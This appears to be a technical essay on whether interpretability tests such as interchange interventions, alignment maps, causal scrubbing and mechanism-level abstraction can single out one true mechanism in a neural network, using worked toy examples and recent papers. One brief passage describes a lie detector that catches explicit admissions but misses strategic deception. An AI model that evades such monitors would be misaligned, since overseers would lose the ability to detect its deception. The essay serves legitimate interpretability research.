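The simplicity of the high-level model cannot decide between the alignments because both use the same chain. Comparing the alignment maps as well does not help, since each map reads one input. Replacing $X_2$ with $X_1$ in the map is a small edit that leaves the hard-to-vary score unchanged. When the two inputs are equal, one source of the signal can be swapped for the other as easily as Demeter can be swapped for another god in the myth that explains the seasons.

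Simplicity counts against the two maps that compute $Y_1$ from both inputs, such as "1 only if both inputs are 1". But it would count against that map even in a network where $X_3$ really is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occurred in that network, simplicity would wrongly favour a map that copies one input. A virtue such as simplicity can therefore indicate truth in general and still mislead in a particular case.

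Background knowledge can break the tie. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation's prior probability among the virtues. An engineer who has read the weights would give the $X_2$ alignment a very low prior probability, but she would then be choosing based on what she knows about the mechanism.

The same is true of compact proofs, a method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider promising. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that a network's performance cannot fall below a certain level, and a program checks the proof against the weights. Better explanations should allow shorter proofs and tighter limits. In the five-variable model, the rules $X_3 = X_1$ and $X_5 = X_3$ are enough to prove that the output equals $x_1$. Proving that it equals $x_2$ also requires the premise $x_1 = x_2$. This gives a reason to prefer the $X_1$ alignment, but only because the proof starts from the low-level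 rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that nobody yet knows how to get such informative guarantees for much larger models.

Among the virtues in the table, only fruitfulness separates the alignments, and it does so only if unequal inputs turn up later.

### Inputs that arise later

The main objection to the pragmatic view is that an explanation's usefulness depends on later inputs, which people often cannot foresee when they accept the explanation. If a share $p$ of later inputs has $x_1 \ne x_2$, the $X_2$ alignment mispredicts exactly that share. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and finds that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in all of them. If $p$ were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, because $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. She can be fairly confident that $p$ is smaller than that, but only while inputs keep coming from the same source. If the network gets new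 users, or an attacker chooses the inputs, her sample is no longer evidence about $p$.

Joshi and colleagues argue against pragmatists that success on a proxy task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a related objection about research in general. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, so people who work only towards foreseeable benefits may miss the most important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious steps.

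Pragmatists can answer that they already expect proxy tasks to go wrong. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to look for ways a proxy could mislead them, test on different kinds of data, and replace the proxy if it stops tracking the goal.

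A proxy task can also test a claim about a mechanism. If a single direction in a model's activations mediates its refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Pragmatists can therefore investigate mechanisms whenever doing so serves their purpose.

They can also ask how much of the mechanism a purpose requires. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that this varies. To sort texts into two classes, it may be enough to know a network's features up to a linear remixing, which preserves any straight dividing line between the classes. To steer a network towards a concept, researchers need to know the group of directions that carries it, but not each direction separately. To edit a single piece of knowledge, they need to know the individual elements. Someone who only wants to sort texts would gain nothing from the precision that editing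 requires.

Testing on different data is a good answer where researchers can guess what might change. But if it never occurs to a tester that $x_1$ and $x_2$ could differ, such tests will help only by luck. Looking for the actual mechanism protects her better if she can find it without having to guess what might change. She can do this in the five-variable model by reading the weights. A language model has too many weights to interpret directly, so she has to rely largely on interventions, and she must choose the inputs for those too.

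## Do the tests single out one mechanism?

If an explanation must describe the actual mechanism, the tests must be able to distinguish that mechanism from the alternatives. In the five-variable example, both alignments pass because the inputs are always equal, and a single run on (1, 0) would distinguish them. In other cases, conflicting explanations can pass the standard tests even when researchers include every possible input. The criteria then lack identifiability, meaning that they admit more than one explanation.

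Researchers rarely say outright that they expect a unique explanation, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that phrases like "discover the circuit" for a task imply it. To test whether explanations are unique, the team trained networks small enough for a computer to list almost all the candidates.

### Counting the explanations of one network

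Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned XOR, a logical function that is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. A network needs intermediate steps to compute XOR. For instance, it could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one input is 0, and then whether both conditions hold. A mechanistic explanation has to state which steps this network takes and which neurons carry them out.

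Researchers can start from the network, by finding a circuit that solves the task on its own and then interpreting its neurons. They can also start from an algorithm and search the network for its variables. Méloux and colleagues did both, which gave them four counts:

| Candidates | Condition for passing | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Right answers with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
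| Interpretations of these circuits | Each neuron's activations fit a logic gate | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Algorithms | IIA of 100% somewhere in the network | Both of the two tested |
| Locations of these algorithms | IIA of 100% | 159 |

That makes 45,702 explanations of one tiny network, and most conflict. By the researchers' definition, two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

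Méloux and colleagues define IIA over every pair of possible inputs, which is strict enough to rule out the $X_2$ alignment. Even so, 159 candidates in the XOR network meet this standard.

### Two readings of one circuit

A second XOR network of the same size shows how such a tie arises. It had 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 interpretations in total. One of the twelve sparsest circuits had 24 interpretations, and two of these differ on a pair of neurons in the first hidden layer, $h_1$ and $h_2$.

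The published cut-offs imply that both neurons are most active on (0, 0), less active when exactly one input is 1, and least active on (1, 1). Each neuron therefore has three levels, but an interpretation may use only the values 0 and 1, so it has to group the middle level with either the highest or the lowest. Grouping it with the highest gives "not both inputs are 1", while grouping it with the lowest gives "neither input is 1".

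| Inputs | Level of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | "Not both" | "Neither" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | high | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | middle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | low | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading A assigns "not both" to $h_1$ and "neither" to $h_2$, and Reading B swaps them. In both readings, the rest of the circuit outputs 1 exactly when "not both" is 1 and "neither" is 0. Both readings match the circuit on all four inputs.

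The readings predict opposite outputs for an interchange intervention. Suppose an experimenter runs the circuit on (0, 0) but gives $h_1$ its value from (1, 1), so that $h_1$ is low and $h_2$ is high. Under reading A, "not both" is 0, so the output should be 0. Under reading B, "not both" is 1 and "neither" is 0, so the output should be 1. At most one of these predictions can be right, but the test for interpretations checks neither, because it uses only ordinary runs and none of them makes $h_1$ low while $h_2$ is high.

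The gap from the five-variable example also occurs inside the network. The data now include every input, but two neurons still vary together because both depend on the same inputs.

Some of the 24 interpretations are more alike than these two and differ only in what a gate would output for a combination of values that never occurs. The large totals therefore overstate the number of distinct procedures, though there is clearly more than one.

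We cannot use simplicity to choose between readings A and B, because they belong to the same circuit, which makes them equally sparse, and they use the same gates. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity identified a single explanation in their experiments. They also ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

Interchange interventions come closer to singling out one mechanism. For the second network, the researchers listed 56 formulas for XOR built from "and", "or" and "not". Only four had a perfect IIA, at twelve locations in total. Two of the four are the same formula with some gates negated, and the other two add a redundant step. The plainest formula, "at least one, and not both", passed only with "not both" in $h_2$. This favours reading B, although the researchers tested the whole network, not the isolated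 circuit.

But the tests did not determine whether the step "at least one" is in $h_1$ or in a third neuron, $h_3$, because both locations had an IIA of 100%. An explanation that places the step only in $h_1$ conflicts with one that places it only in $h_3$.

### Larger networks and other training conditions

A network this small might be a special case. Méloux and colleagues therefore varied the size of the hidden layers, the number of tasks and the way they trained the networks:

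| Change | Explanations found from circuits | Explanations found from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Noise in the training inputs | Average rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Some inputs more common in training | More | No significant change |
| Up to four logic gates learned at once | Fewer | Fewer |
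| Training to a lower error | Little change | Slightly fewer algorithms |

In the experiment on size, the medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. The medians for circuits are also underestimates, because the computer checked only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm in exactly one place, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

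Noise nearly halved the number of perfect circuits, from an average of 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,270 to 16,400. Learning several gates at once was the only change that clearly reduced the number of explanations under both strategies, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each task. Adding gates beyond four made no significant difference. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so this result offers some hope that they have fewer explanations, but the networks that learned several gates still had many.

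The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search fully, so they searched only its last layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

Nobody has done a comparable count for a language model. Zhang and colleagues examined four circuits for choosing between two names. These circuits hint at a similar tie, but none of them was perfect. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result might not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

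Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that pragmatists can accept several explanations. For people who can't, the paper suggests stricter criteria, such as requiring researchers to justify what an explanation leaves out. IIA tests the neurons that an explanation names and provides little evidence about the others. Under the stricter criterion, a researcher who locates "at least one" in $h_1$ would also have to show that $h_3$ doesn't matter. Li and colleagues were able to choose between two equivalent formulas for their logic task, but deciding between two named candidates is easier than showing that no third one fits.

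### The theorem about unrestricted maps

The alignment maps in these experiments pair a variable with only one or a few neurons and determine its value from their activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations.

Such a map, $\phi$, recodes the activations of a layer as an equally long list of new numbers and assigns each high-level variable its own positions in that list. To intervene, an experimenter recodes the activations from the base run and replaces the numbers for one variable with those from the source run. The inverse map, $\phi^{-1}$, turns the list back into activations, and the network continues from there.

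The five-variable model, which copies $x_1$ to the output through $X_3$ and keeps $x_2$ in $X_4$, shows how much a map can contribute. Consider an algorithm that reaches the same output by a detour:

$$V = [x_1 \ne x_2], \qquad O = [V \ne x_2]$$

The square brackets again give 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The algorithm compares the inputs and then compares the result with $x_2$, which always gives back $x_1$. Nothing in the five-variable model compares anything. But the following map does:

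$$\phi(X_3, X_4) = \big([X_3 \ne X_4],\; X_4\big)$$

Its first number, $v$, serves as $V$. The inverse map uses $v$ and the second number, $w$, to restore the original values $X_3 = [v \ne w]$ and $X_4 = w$.

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0), the base gives $v$ = 1 and $w$ = 1, and the source gives $v$ = 0. The interchange therefore changes the base's pair to $v$ = 0 and $w$ = 1. The inverse map turns this pair into $X_3$ = 1, and the output becomes 1. The algorithm predicts the same output, since $V$ = 0 and $x_2$ = 1 give $O$ = 1. But $x_1$ is 0 in both runs, so the 1 came from the map, since a model that only copies $x_1$ could not have produced it by itself.

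The two models agree in this way on all sixteen pairs of inputs. The detour therefore predicts every output correctly and has an IIA of 100%, with no scope condition, but it is still a false account of the model.

Sutter and colleagues proved that something similar is possible very generally. If a network meets five conditions, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is a map under which the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In plain words, the conditions are:

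- The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless. All finite texts meet this condition.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that would make the network give it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets a neuron of its own in a suitable order, and each layer has at least one neuron to spare.
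- The network already solves the task.

The researchers state their result in the abstract as "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm", but the last condition limits the theorem to networks and algorithms that give the same answers. They consider the conditions reasonable. They prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, almost surely meets the second condition before training if its numbers have unlimited precision. They concede that the third can fail, because some language models may be unable to produce every word in their vocabulary.

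### Why the proof works

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It starts with the activation patterns that can occur in a layer before anyone intervenes there. The inputs can be listed, so these patterns can be too. There are far more real numbers than items in any list, so the map can give each pattern a different number in every place of the recoded layer. Each number identifies the whole pattern, and with it everything the algorithm has computed so far, so a lookup table can read any variable from any place.

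When an experimenter replaces some of these numbers with those from another run, the result is usually a mixture that no ordinary run produces, so the builder of the map is free to choose which activations it maps to. The mixture still contains enough information to determine the algorithm's answer, so the builder picks activations that make the network give that answer. The third condition guarantees that at least one such pattern of activations exists. Small changes to it leave the answer the same, so there are infinitely many, and the builder can choose a new one for every mixture, which keeps the map invertible. The spare neuron carries a record of the earlier variables, and the builder moves on to the next layer.

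A map built like this contains the algorithm's answers to every possible test. Sutter and colleagues themselves call it a form of extreme overfitting.

The theorem concerns input-restricted abstraction, in which an experimenter may force only values that arise when the network runs on some input, possibly after other interventions of the same kind. Researchers normally test this version, and interchange interventions are the standard example. The inputs themselves can include every text, so adding inputs does not defeat the construction, although it does defeat the $X_2$ alignment. The theorem leaves open what happens if experimenters can also force values that no run produces.

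The same holds when an algorithm and a network agree only on some inputs, such as those with $x_1 = x_2$, because those inputs can be treated as the whole task. If a network has the required structure and its outputs match the algorithm's on a given set of inputs, some map also makes the two match under interventions for those inputs. With unrestricted maps, the interventional claim is therefore no stronger than the claim about outputs, and passing the test adds no evidence about the mechanism.

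### Trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest kind pairs variables with individual neurons. Linear maps, which DAS uses, can also pair a variable with a direction across many neurons. The most flexible maps are small invertible neural networks.

Their first task was to compare two pairs of objects, a task that psychologists give to children and animals. A three-layer network solved it with over 99% accuracy. The researchers tested two algorithms. The natural one starts by comparing the objects within each pair, while the other compares only the first pair in advance. With linear maps, the IIA of both fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are no longer stored separately there. With flexible maps, the IIA was nearly perfect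 in every layer, so these maps alone would give no evidence of where the comparisons take place.

The search did not find a map for every algorithm. A third algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect their maps were too small, because the network's activations seem to contain the first object.

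They then tested the same network before training, when its weights were random and it could not do the task. With the most flexible map, the algorithm that compares both pairs still had an IIA of over 80%. As training went on, simpler maps also began to score well.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used Pythia, a family of language models, on the task of choosing between two names. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names, including the right answer, come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task.

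With a flexible map at the middle layer, untrained models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. An untrained model has learned nothing about names, so a perfect score can't mean that it uses the algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they don't solve the task, so the problem also occurs in practice where the proof doesn't apply. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before it. The researchers suggest that their activations had become less varied, which made the relevant information harder to extract with the map.

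They also followed the largest model through its training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout, including before the first step. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect IIA only later. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

The learned maps also worked on new sentences, so they had not simply memorized their training examples. But the IIA was low when the researchers trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on a completely different set, so the maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read their order.

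### What linear maps rule out and what they assume

A linear map can combine activations only by multiplying them by fixed numbers and adding them up. It cannot perform the comparison in the detour through $V$. Suppose a network has the structure of the five-variable model and counts its output as 1 when $X_3$ is above a cut-off. If the base is (0, 0), an interchange through any linear map gives

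$$X_3 = a x_1 + b x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the source's inputs and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map. The detour predicts an output of 1 for the sources (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $a$ and $b$ must both be above the cut-off. It predicts 0 for the source (0, 0), so the cut-off cannot be negative. But then $a + b$ is above the cut-off too, and the output for (1, 1) is 1, where the detour predicts 0. No linear map can make the detour pass.

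The proof of the theorem fails for linear maps for a similar reason. It needs a map that treats every mixture of numbers separately, but a linear map has to apply the same weights to all of them. If a linear map gives a high score, most of the computation must therefore happen in the network. Sutter and colleagues caution that even linear maps may have learned part of the task, because their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

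Researchers who restrict the maps to linear ones assume that the network stores the relevant information linearly, in directions or flat subspaces of its activations. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction does not require it, and networks compute with non-linear functions, so there is no general reason why it should hold. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Such findings don't all contradict the hypothesis, since some researchers define it broadly enough to allow features with several dimensions. But if a network stores a variable in a form that no linear map can isolate, a search with linear maps will miss it, and a researcher may wrongly reject a true explanation.

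The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps can miss a real mechanism, while flexible maps can make a false one pass. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. Researchers who trained probes faced the same problem, because a powerful enough probe can memorize a property instead of finding it in the network. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorize, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on a solution. The results from untrained models suggest also testing the map on a network with random weights. If it scores as well there as on the trained network, its score is no evidence about what the trained network has learned.

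Requiring the map to be linear doesn't break the tie between $h_1$ and $h_3$. Each of those explanations reads one neuron, which is simpler than most linear maps, and passes without any hidden computation in the map. They tie because the network contains more than one part that fits the same description, and the tests don't distinguish between those parts. The untrained Pythia models contain no part that fits the description being tested, and the map supplies the missing steps, so limiting the map addresses that problem. To separate $h_1$ from $h_3$, researchers need further tests, or a criterion that also covers the neurons an explanation leaves out.

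### Comparing networks without naming their mechanism

If the tests cannot settle which explanation of a network is right, they may still show whether two networks work in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to check this without stating the explanation. They accept Méloux and colleagues' finding that circuits and explanations do not match one to one. They compare families of networks that should share an explanation, instead of comparing single circuits.

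They first make a family of variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, on the assumption that this leaves the explanation intact. They then measure how close two networks are by how well a linear transformation can convert the activations of one into those of the other. The score is 0 if a network's variants are always closer to it than the other network is, and 1 if the two families can't be told apart by closeness.

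To test the method on known mechanisms, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers for each procedure, all with at least 96% accuracy. Pairs of networks with the same procedure had high scores. Pairs with one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01, although their outputs were almost identical. The method can therefore detect a difference in mechanism that comparing outputs would miss.

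A comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing between two names gave average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. The four sorting procedures differ by design, but their average score when compared with one another was 0.43. GPT-2's prediction of words in general scored 0.48 when compared with its identification of parts of speech, even though these are quite different tasks.

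The method also has both identifiability problems. To make the variants, a researcher has to know which components are outside the circuit, and in a network with 85 perfect circuits, that depends on which circuit she picks. The measure of closeness is linear, so it may fail for networks that store information nonlinearly. Sun and Toneva also note, citing Sutter and colleagues, that if every alignment map counts, almost any circuit can implement a given explanation, so comparisons between explanations are uninformative.

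Sun and Toneva hope that researchers will be able to study a small model in place of a large one, which would save a lot of work. In their results, the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters count as equivalent on the names task, so they conclude that interpreting the smaller one is enough. But if several conflicting explanations fit the smaller model, the comparison gives no reason to prefer any of them for the larger one.

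## Which interventions can expose a wrong explanation?

To choose between two explanations that pass the same tests, researchers need a test for which they predict different results. In the five-variable example, the $X_1$ and $X_2$ alignments perform equally well on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), even when an experimenter sets the value of the middle variable. None of those tests changes one input while the other stays the same.

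### Swapping one input

An interchange intervention on $Y_1$, the first variable of the chain, changes only one input. Suppose the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1). Under the $X_2$ alignment, the experimenter copies only the source's $x_2$ into the base, creating the input (0, 1). The low-level model outputs 0, because $X_3$ copies $X_1$, but the chain predicts 1.

| Base | Source | Alignment | New input | Actual output | Chain |
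|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | $X_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | $X_2$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | $X_1$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | $X_2$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 (wrong) |

Two more pairs use the same input as base and source, so they match automatically. The IIA for $Y_1$ is therefore 100% under the $X_1$ alignment and 50% under the $X_2$ alignment. Jørgensen's puzzle excludes this test because it allows interventions only on intermediate variables.

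Every value in the swap comes from (0, 0) or (1, 1), but the combination violates the condition $x_1 = x_2$. A defender of the $X_2$ alignment can object that she never claimed anything about (0, 1). That is a good reply if she claimed only to predict outputs, but not if she claimed that $X_3$ gets its value from $X_2$, because that claim also covers cases where $X_2$ changes and $X_1$ does not.

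She also can't object to the swap merely because it creates an unnatural state. Forcing $X_3$ to 1 on the input (0, 0) creates one too, since no input produces the resulting five values (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), and she counted the tests on $Y_2$ in her favour.

Whether the swap leaves the scope depends on which variable the model starts from. Suppose the five variables belong to a larger network with a single input $W$, which both $X_1$ and $X_2$ copy. The only possible inputs are $W$ = 0 and $W$ = 1, so the explanation needs no scope condition. Suppose also that the chain starts with a new variable $Y_0$ for $W$, which makes $Y_1$ an intermediate variable. If $Y_1$ is set to 1 while $W$ is 0, the chain predicts an output of 1. Under the $X_2$ alignment, the corresponding intervention sets $X_2$ to 1 in the network, but the output stays at 0. The $X_2$ alignment now fails Jørgensen's own version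 of the test, although the rules for $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ have not changed.

### What counts as setting a variable

A defender might also say that changing $X_2$ alone is not a proper way to set $Y_1$. Jørgensen and colleagues show how such a reply can protect a model from a failed prediction. In their example, Sofia believes that quantity A causes quantity B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will stay the same. Omar makes B equal 5, but A's distribution changes too. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on A as well. When he tries again and A's distribution stays the same, she declares her model confirmed.

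Sofia's prediction could not have failed, because she counts an action as an intervention on B only if it leaves A's distribution unchanged, which is the result she predicted. Someone who believed that B causes A could watch the same experiments and would also see her prediction come true. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this circular reading, every causal model that fits the data from before any intervention also makes correct predictions about interventions. They also prove that any way of matching actions to interventions that has four properties they consider desirable must be circular. They then examine five non-circular alternatives, each of which lacks at least one of those properties.

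Most of this difficulty disappears for the activations of a neural network. An engineer can set $X_2$ to 1 by changing one number in a running program and check that she changed nothing else, whereas Omar could only observe A and B and guess what his action had done.

The same difficulty arises with high-level variables, because researchers have to decide which change to the network counts as setting $Y_1$. If they decide after seeing the result, they repeat Sofia's mistake. Distributed alignment search comes close to this during training, since it looks for the directions in which swaps produce the predicted outputs. Researchers can then test those directions on new pairs of inputs. The explanation could fail this test, because they chose the intervention before seeing its result.

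A defender of the $X_2$ alignment may also say in advance that setting $Y_1$ to 1 means setting both inputs to 1. Her explanation then passes every test, but only as a claim about the inputs' common value, and it no longer identifies $X_2$ as the source.

### Matching dependencies to the wiring

Researchers who can read a network's wiring can expose the wrong alignment without going outside the scope. They can require every dependency in the high-level model to match a path in the low-level model, much as Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement does. The $X_1$ alignment passes this test, but the $X_2$ alignment fails because no path leads from $X_2$ to $X_3$.

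In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull propose a stricter relation of this general kind, which they call mechanism-level causal abstraction. Ordinary causal abstraction compares whole models under matched interventions. The stricter relation also assigns to each high-level rule a piece of the low-level model that carries it out. If $f_V$ is the rule for a high-level variable $V$ and $g_V$ is the matching piece, then for all low-level values $p$ of the variables that $V$ depends on:

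$$\tau\big(g_V(p)\big) = f_V\big(\tau(p)\big)$$

In one example, 99 people vote on a petition. The low-level model has a variable for each vote and one for the total. The high-level model has variables only for the number of "yes" votes in each of three groups of 33 and for whether the petition passes. The rule for one group's count matches the 33 rules for its members' votes, so each high-level rule corresponds to a separate part of the low-level model.

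Whether such pieces exist depends on the wiring. One condition, which Lorenz and Tull call "full", requires every low-level variable in a parent's group to have a path to the child's group. It exempts high-level inputs such as $Y_1$. The only other dependency in the chain, of $Y_3$ on $Y_2$, matches the real path from $X_3$ to $X_5$, so the $X_2$ alignment meets the condition. Lorenz and Tull also recommend a looser version of their theory, without this condition, for deterministic models such as neural networks.

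Removing the exemption would not help. In their framework, the high-level inputs must together cover all the low-level inputs. Since $Y_1$ is the chain's only input, its group must contain both $X_1$ and $X_2$ under either alignment. The alignments differ only in which of the two values the map uses, so a condition on the groups alone can't distinguish them. Both would fail a path requirement for inputs, because $X_2$ has no path to $X_3$.

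Only the equation remains to be checked. For $Y_2$, the left side is $x_1$, since the low-level piece copies $X_1$, and under the $X_2$ alignment the right side is $x_2$. The equation becomes $x_1 = x_2$, which fails for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and holds for the other two inputs. Mechanism-level abstraction, like ordinary causal abstraction, therefore rules out the $X_2$ alignment only if the inputs considered include some where $x_1 \neq x_2$.

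A structural test can separate the alignments if the group for $Y_1$ contains only the variable that the map uses. Lorenz and Tull note that a high-level rule has a matching piece only if every path from a network input to the variable's group passes through the groups of its parents. This condition holds if the group for $Y_1$ contains only $X_1$, but fails if it contains only $X_2$, because $X_1$ reaches $X_3$ without passing through $X_2$. However, restricting the group to one variable leaves one input in no group, which their definition doesn't allow.

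Trained networks create a further problem because nearly every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. If $X_3 = 0.99X_1 + 0.01X_2$, there is a path from $X_2$ to $X_3$, so both alignments satisfy the simple path requirement. Neither satisfies the condition about paths from the inputs, because each input now reaches $X_3$ without passing through the other. Researchers then have to measure how much each path affects $X_3$, which again requires calculations on particular inputs or interventions.

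The stricter relation does catch other kinds of error. In one of Lorenz and Tull's examples, a high-level variable depends on nothing, but the group of low-level variables that corresponds to it has a path leading into it from another variable's group. The explanation passes every ordinary test of causal abstraction but fails at the level of mechanisms, because no part of the low-level model could produce that group's values without an input. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all useful explanations of real systems would pass the stricter test.

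### Three tests of the same explanation

When a network's wiring doesn't show whether an explanation is correct, whether the explanation passes a test can depend on the kind of intervention used. Researchers have developed several tests for whether a simple model describes a network's computation, and each accepts some explanations that another rejects.

The interchange test behind IIA intervenes on both the network and the explanation, then compares their outputs. Causal scrubbing intervenes only on the network, replacing activations with those from other inputs only in ways that should leave every value in the explanation unchanged. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. Causal scrubbing can also send a variable's value from one input along one path and its value from another input along a second path, so it can test claims such as "this attention head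 matters only to that one".

The test for a locally consistent abstraction checks each step separately. Computing a step in the network and then translating the result must give the same value as translating first and then applying the high-level rule. The test does not trace the step's effect through to the output.

The tests disagree about the $X_2$ alignment even if all data come from (0, 0) and (1, 1). It passes interchanges on $Y_2$ and the local test on ordinary runs, where $X_3$ always equals $x_2$, but causal scrubbing can reject it. If $X_2$ is the source, $X_1$ should not matter, so the tester may give the input (0, 0) the value of $X_1$ from (1, 1). This changes the output from 0 to 1. If the tester draws $X_1$ at random from the two inputs each time, accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

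She would miss this if she compared only average outputs, because the wrong 0s and wrong 1s cancel out and the average stays at 0.5. The standard version of causal scrubbing compares averages over many runs, so she has to average something like accuracy. The replacement also creates the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so causal scrubbing goes outside the scope, as the swap does.

Two other explanations give different patterns. The first is for a network that makes two copies of its input $x$, $A$ and $B$, and outputs their average. The explanation leaves out $B$ and describes the output as a copy of $A$. In ordinary runs the average equals $A$, so the explanation passes the local test. It fails the interchange test because an interchange that sets $A$ to 1 while $B$ is 0 gives an output of 0.5 instead of 1.

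According to the second explanation, which covers the five-variable model with all four inputs, $X_3$ and $X_4$ each store both inputs, and the output is 1 if both stored copies have $x_1$ = 1. Causal scrubbing accepts this explanation because a replacement has to preserve both stored copies, so it can come only from an identical input and changes nothing. The interchange test rejects it because, with the base (1, 0) and the source (0, 1), replacing $X_4$ should change the output to 0, but the output stays at 1.

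| Explanation | Interchange test | Causal scrubbing | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ alignment on (0, 0) and (1, 1) | accepts (if only $Y_2$ is swapped) | rejects (if scored by accuracy) | accepts |
| Only one of two averaged copies matters | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| $X_3$ and $X_4$ each store both inputs | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The local test rejects the last explanation because $X_3$ holds only $x_1$, so no map can recover both inputs from it. Checking intermediate values is an advantage here because the other two tests check only outputs, and would accept invented intermediate steps if a network's output never changed.

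### Pathways that only an intervention activates

The swap gave the right verdict on the five-variable model, but it could give the wrong one on a slightly different model. Add two units that are 0 whenever the inputs are equal:

$$D_1 = \max(0, X_2 - X_1), \qquad D_2 = \max(0, X_1 - X_2), \qquad X_5 = X_3 + D_1 - D_2$$

On (0, 0) and (1, 1), the output still gets its value from $X_1$ through $X_3$. On unequal inputs, the new units correct the output so that it equals $x_2$. Swapping $X_2$ from (1, 1) into (0, 0) now changes the output to 1, as the $X_2$ alignment predicts. The $X_1$ alignment's prediction fails when $X_1$ is swapped instead. Someone who compares only outputs would therefore choose the $X_2$ alignment, even though it names the wrong source for $X_3$. Checking $X_3$ as well would reveal the mistake, because $X_3$ is still 0 after the $X_2$ swap.

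The main argument against testing an explanation outside its scope is that an intervention can put a network into a state that its usual inputs never produce, and the network may then use parts that are normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues raised this concern in 2023 about interventions on directions in a network's activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as arising when an intervention combines activity that has no effect on behaviour with a "dormant" direction, one that never varies across inputs but would affect behaviour if it did.

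A network with three activations is enough to show this. The input $x$ is 0 or 1, and

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad h_3 = 0, \qquad o = h_1 + 2h_3$$

Without an intervention, the output comes from $h_1$ alone, and $h_3$ is always 0. Nothing uses $h_2$. The claim that the network stores $x$ in the direction halfway between $h_2$ and $h_3$ is false, but it has an IIA of 100%. With the base $x$ = 0 and the source $x$ = 1, an interchange along this direction changes the activations from (0, 0, 0) to (0, ½, ½), and the output becomes 1. With base and source reversed, it changes (1, 1, 0) to (1, ½, −½), and the output becomes 0.

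Swapping $h_2$ or $h_3$ alone would have no effect. The effect appears only when the map mixes them, because $h_2$ carries the information and $h_3$ influences the output. Requiring the map to be linear does not prevent this. A method that searches for the best direction may even select such a mixture, since it optimizes for changes in the output.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are in practice. The example can't settle that, because its weights were chosen to produce such a case.

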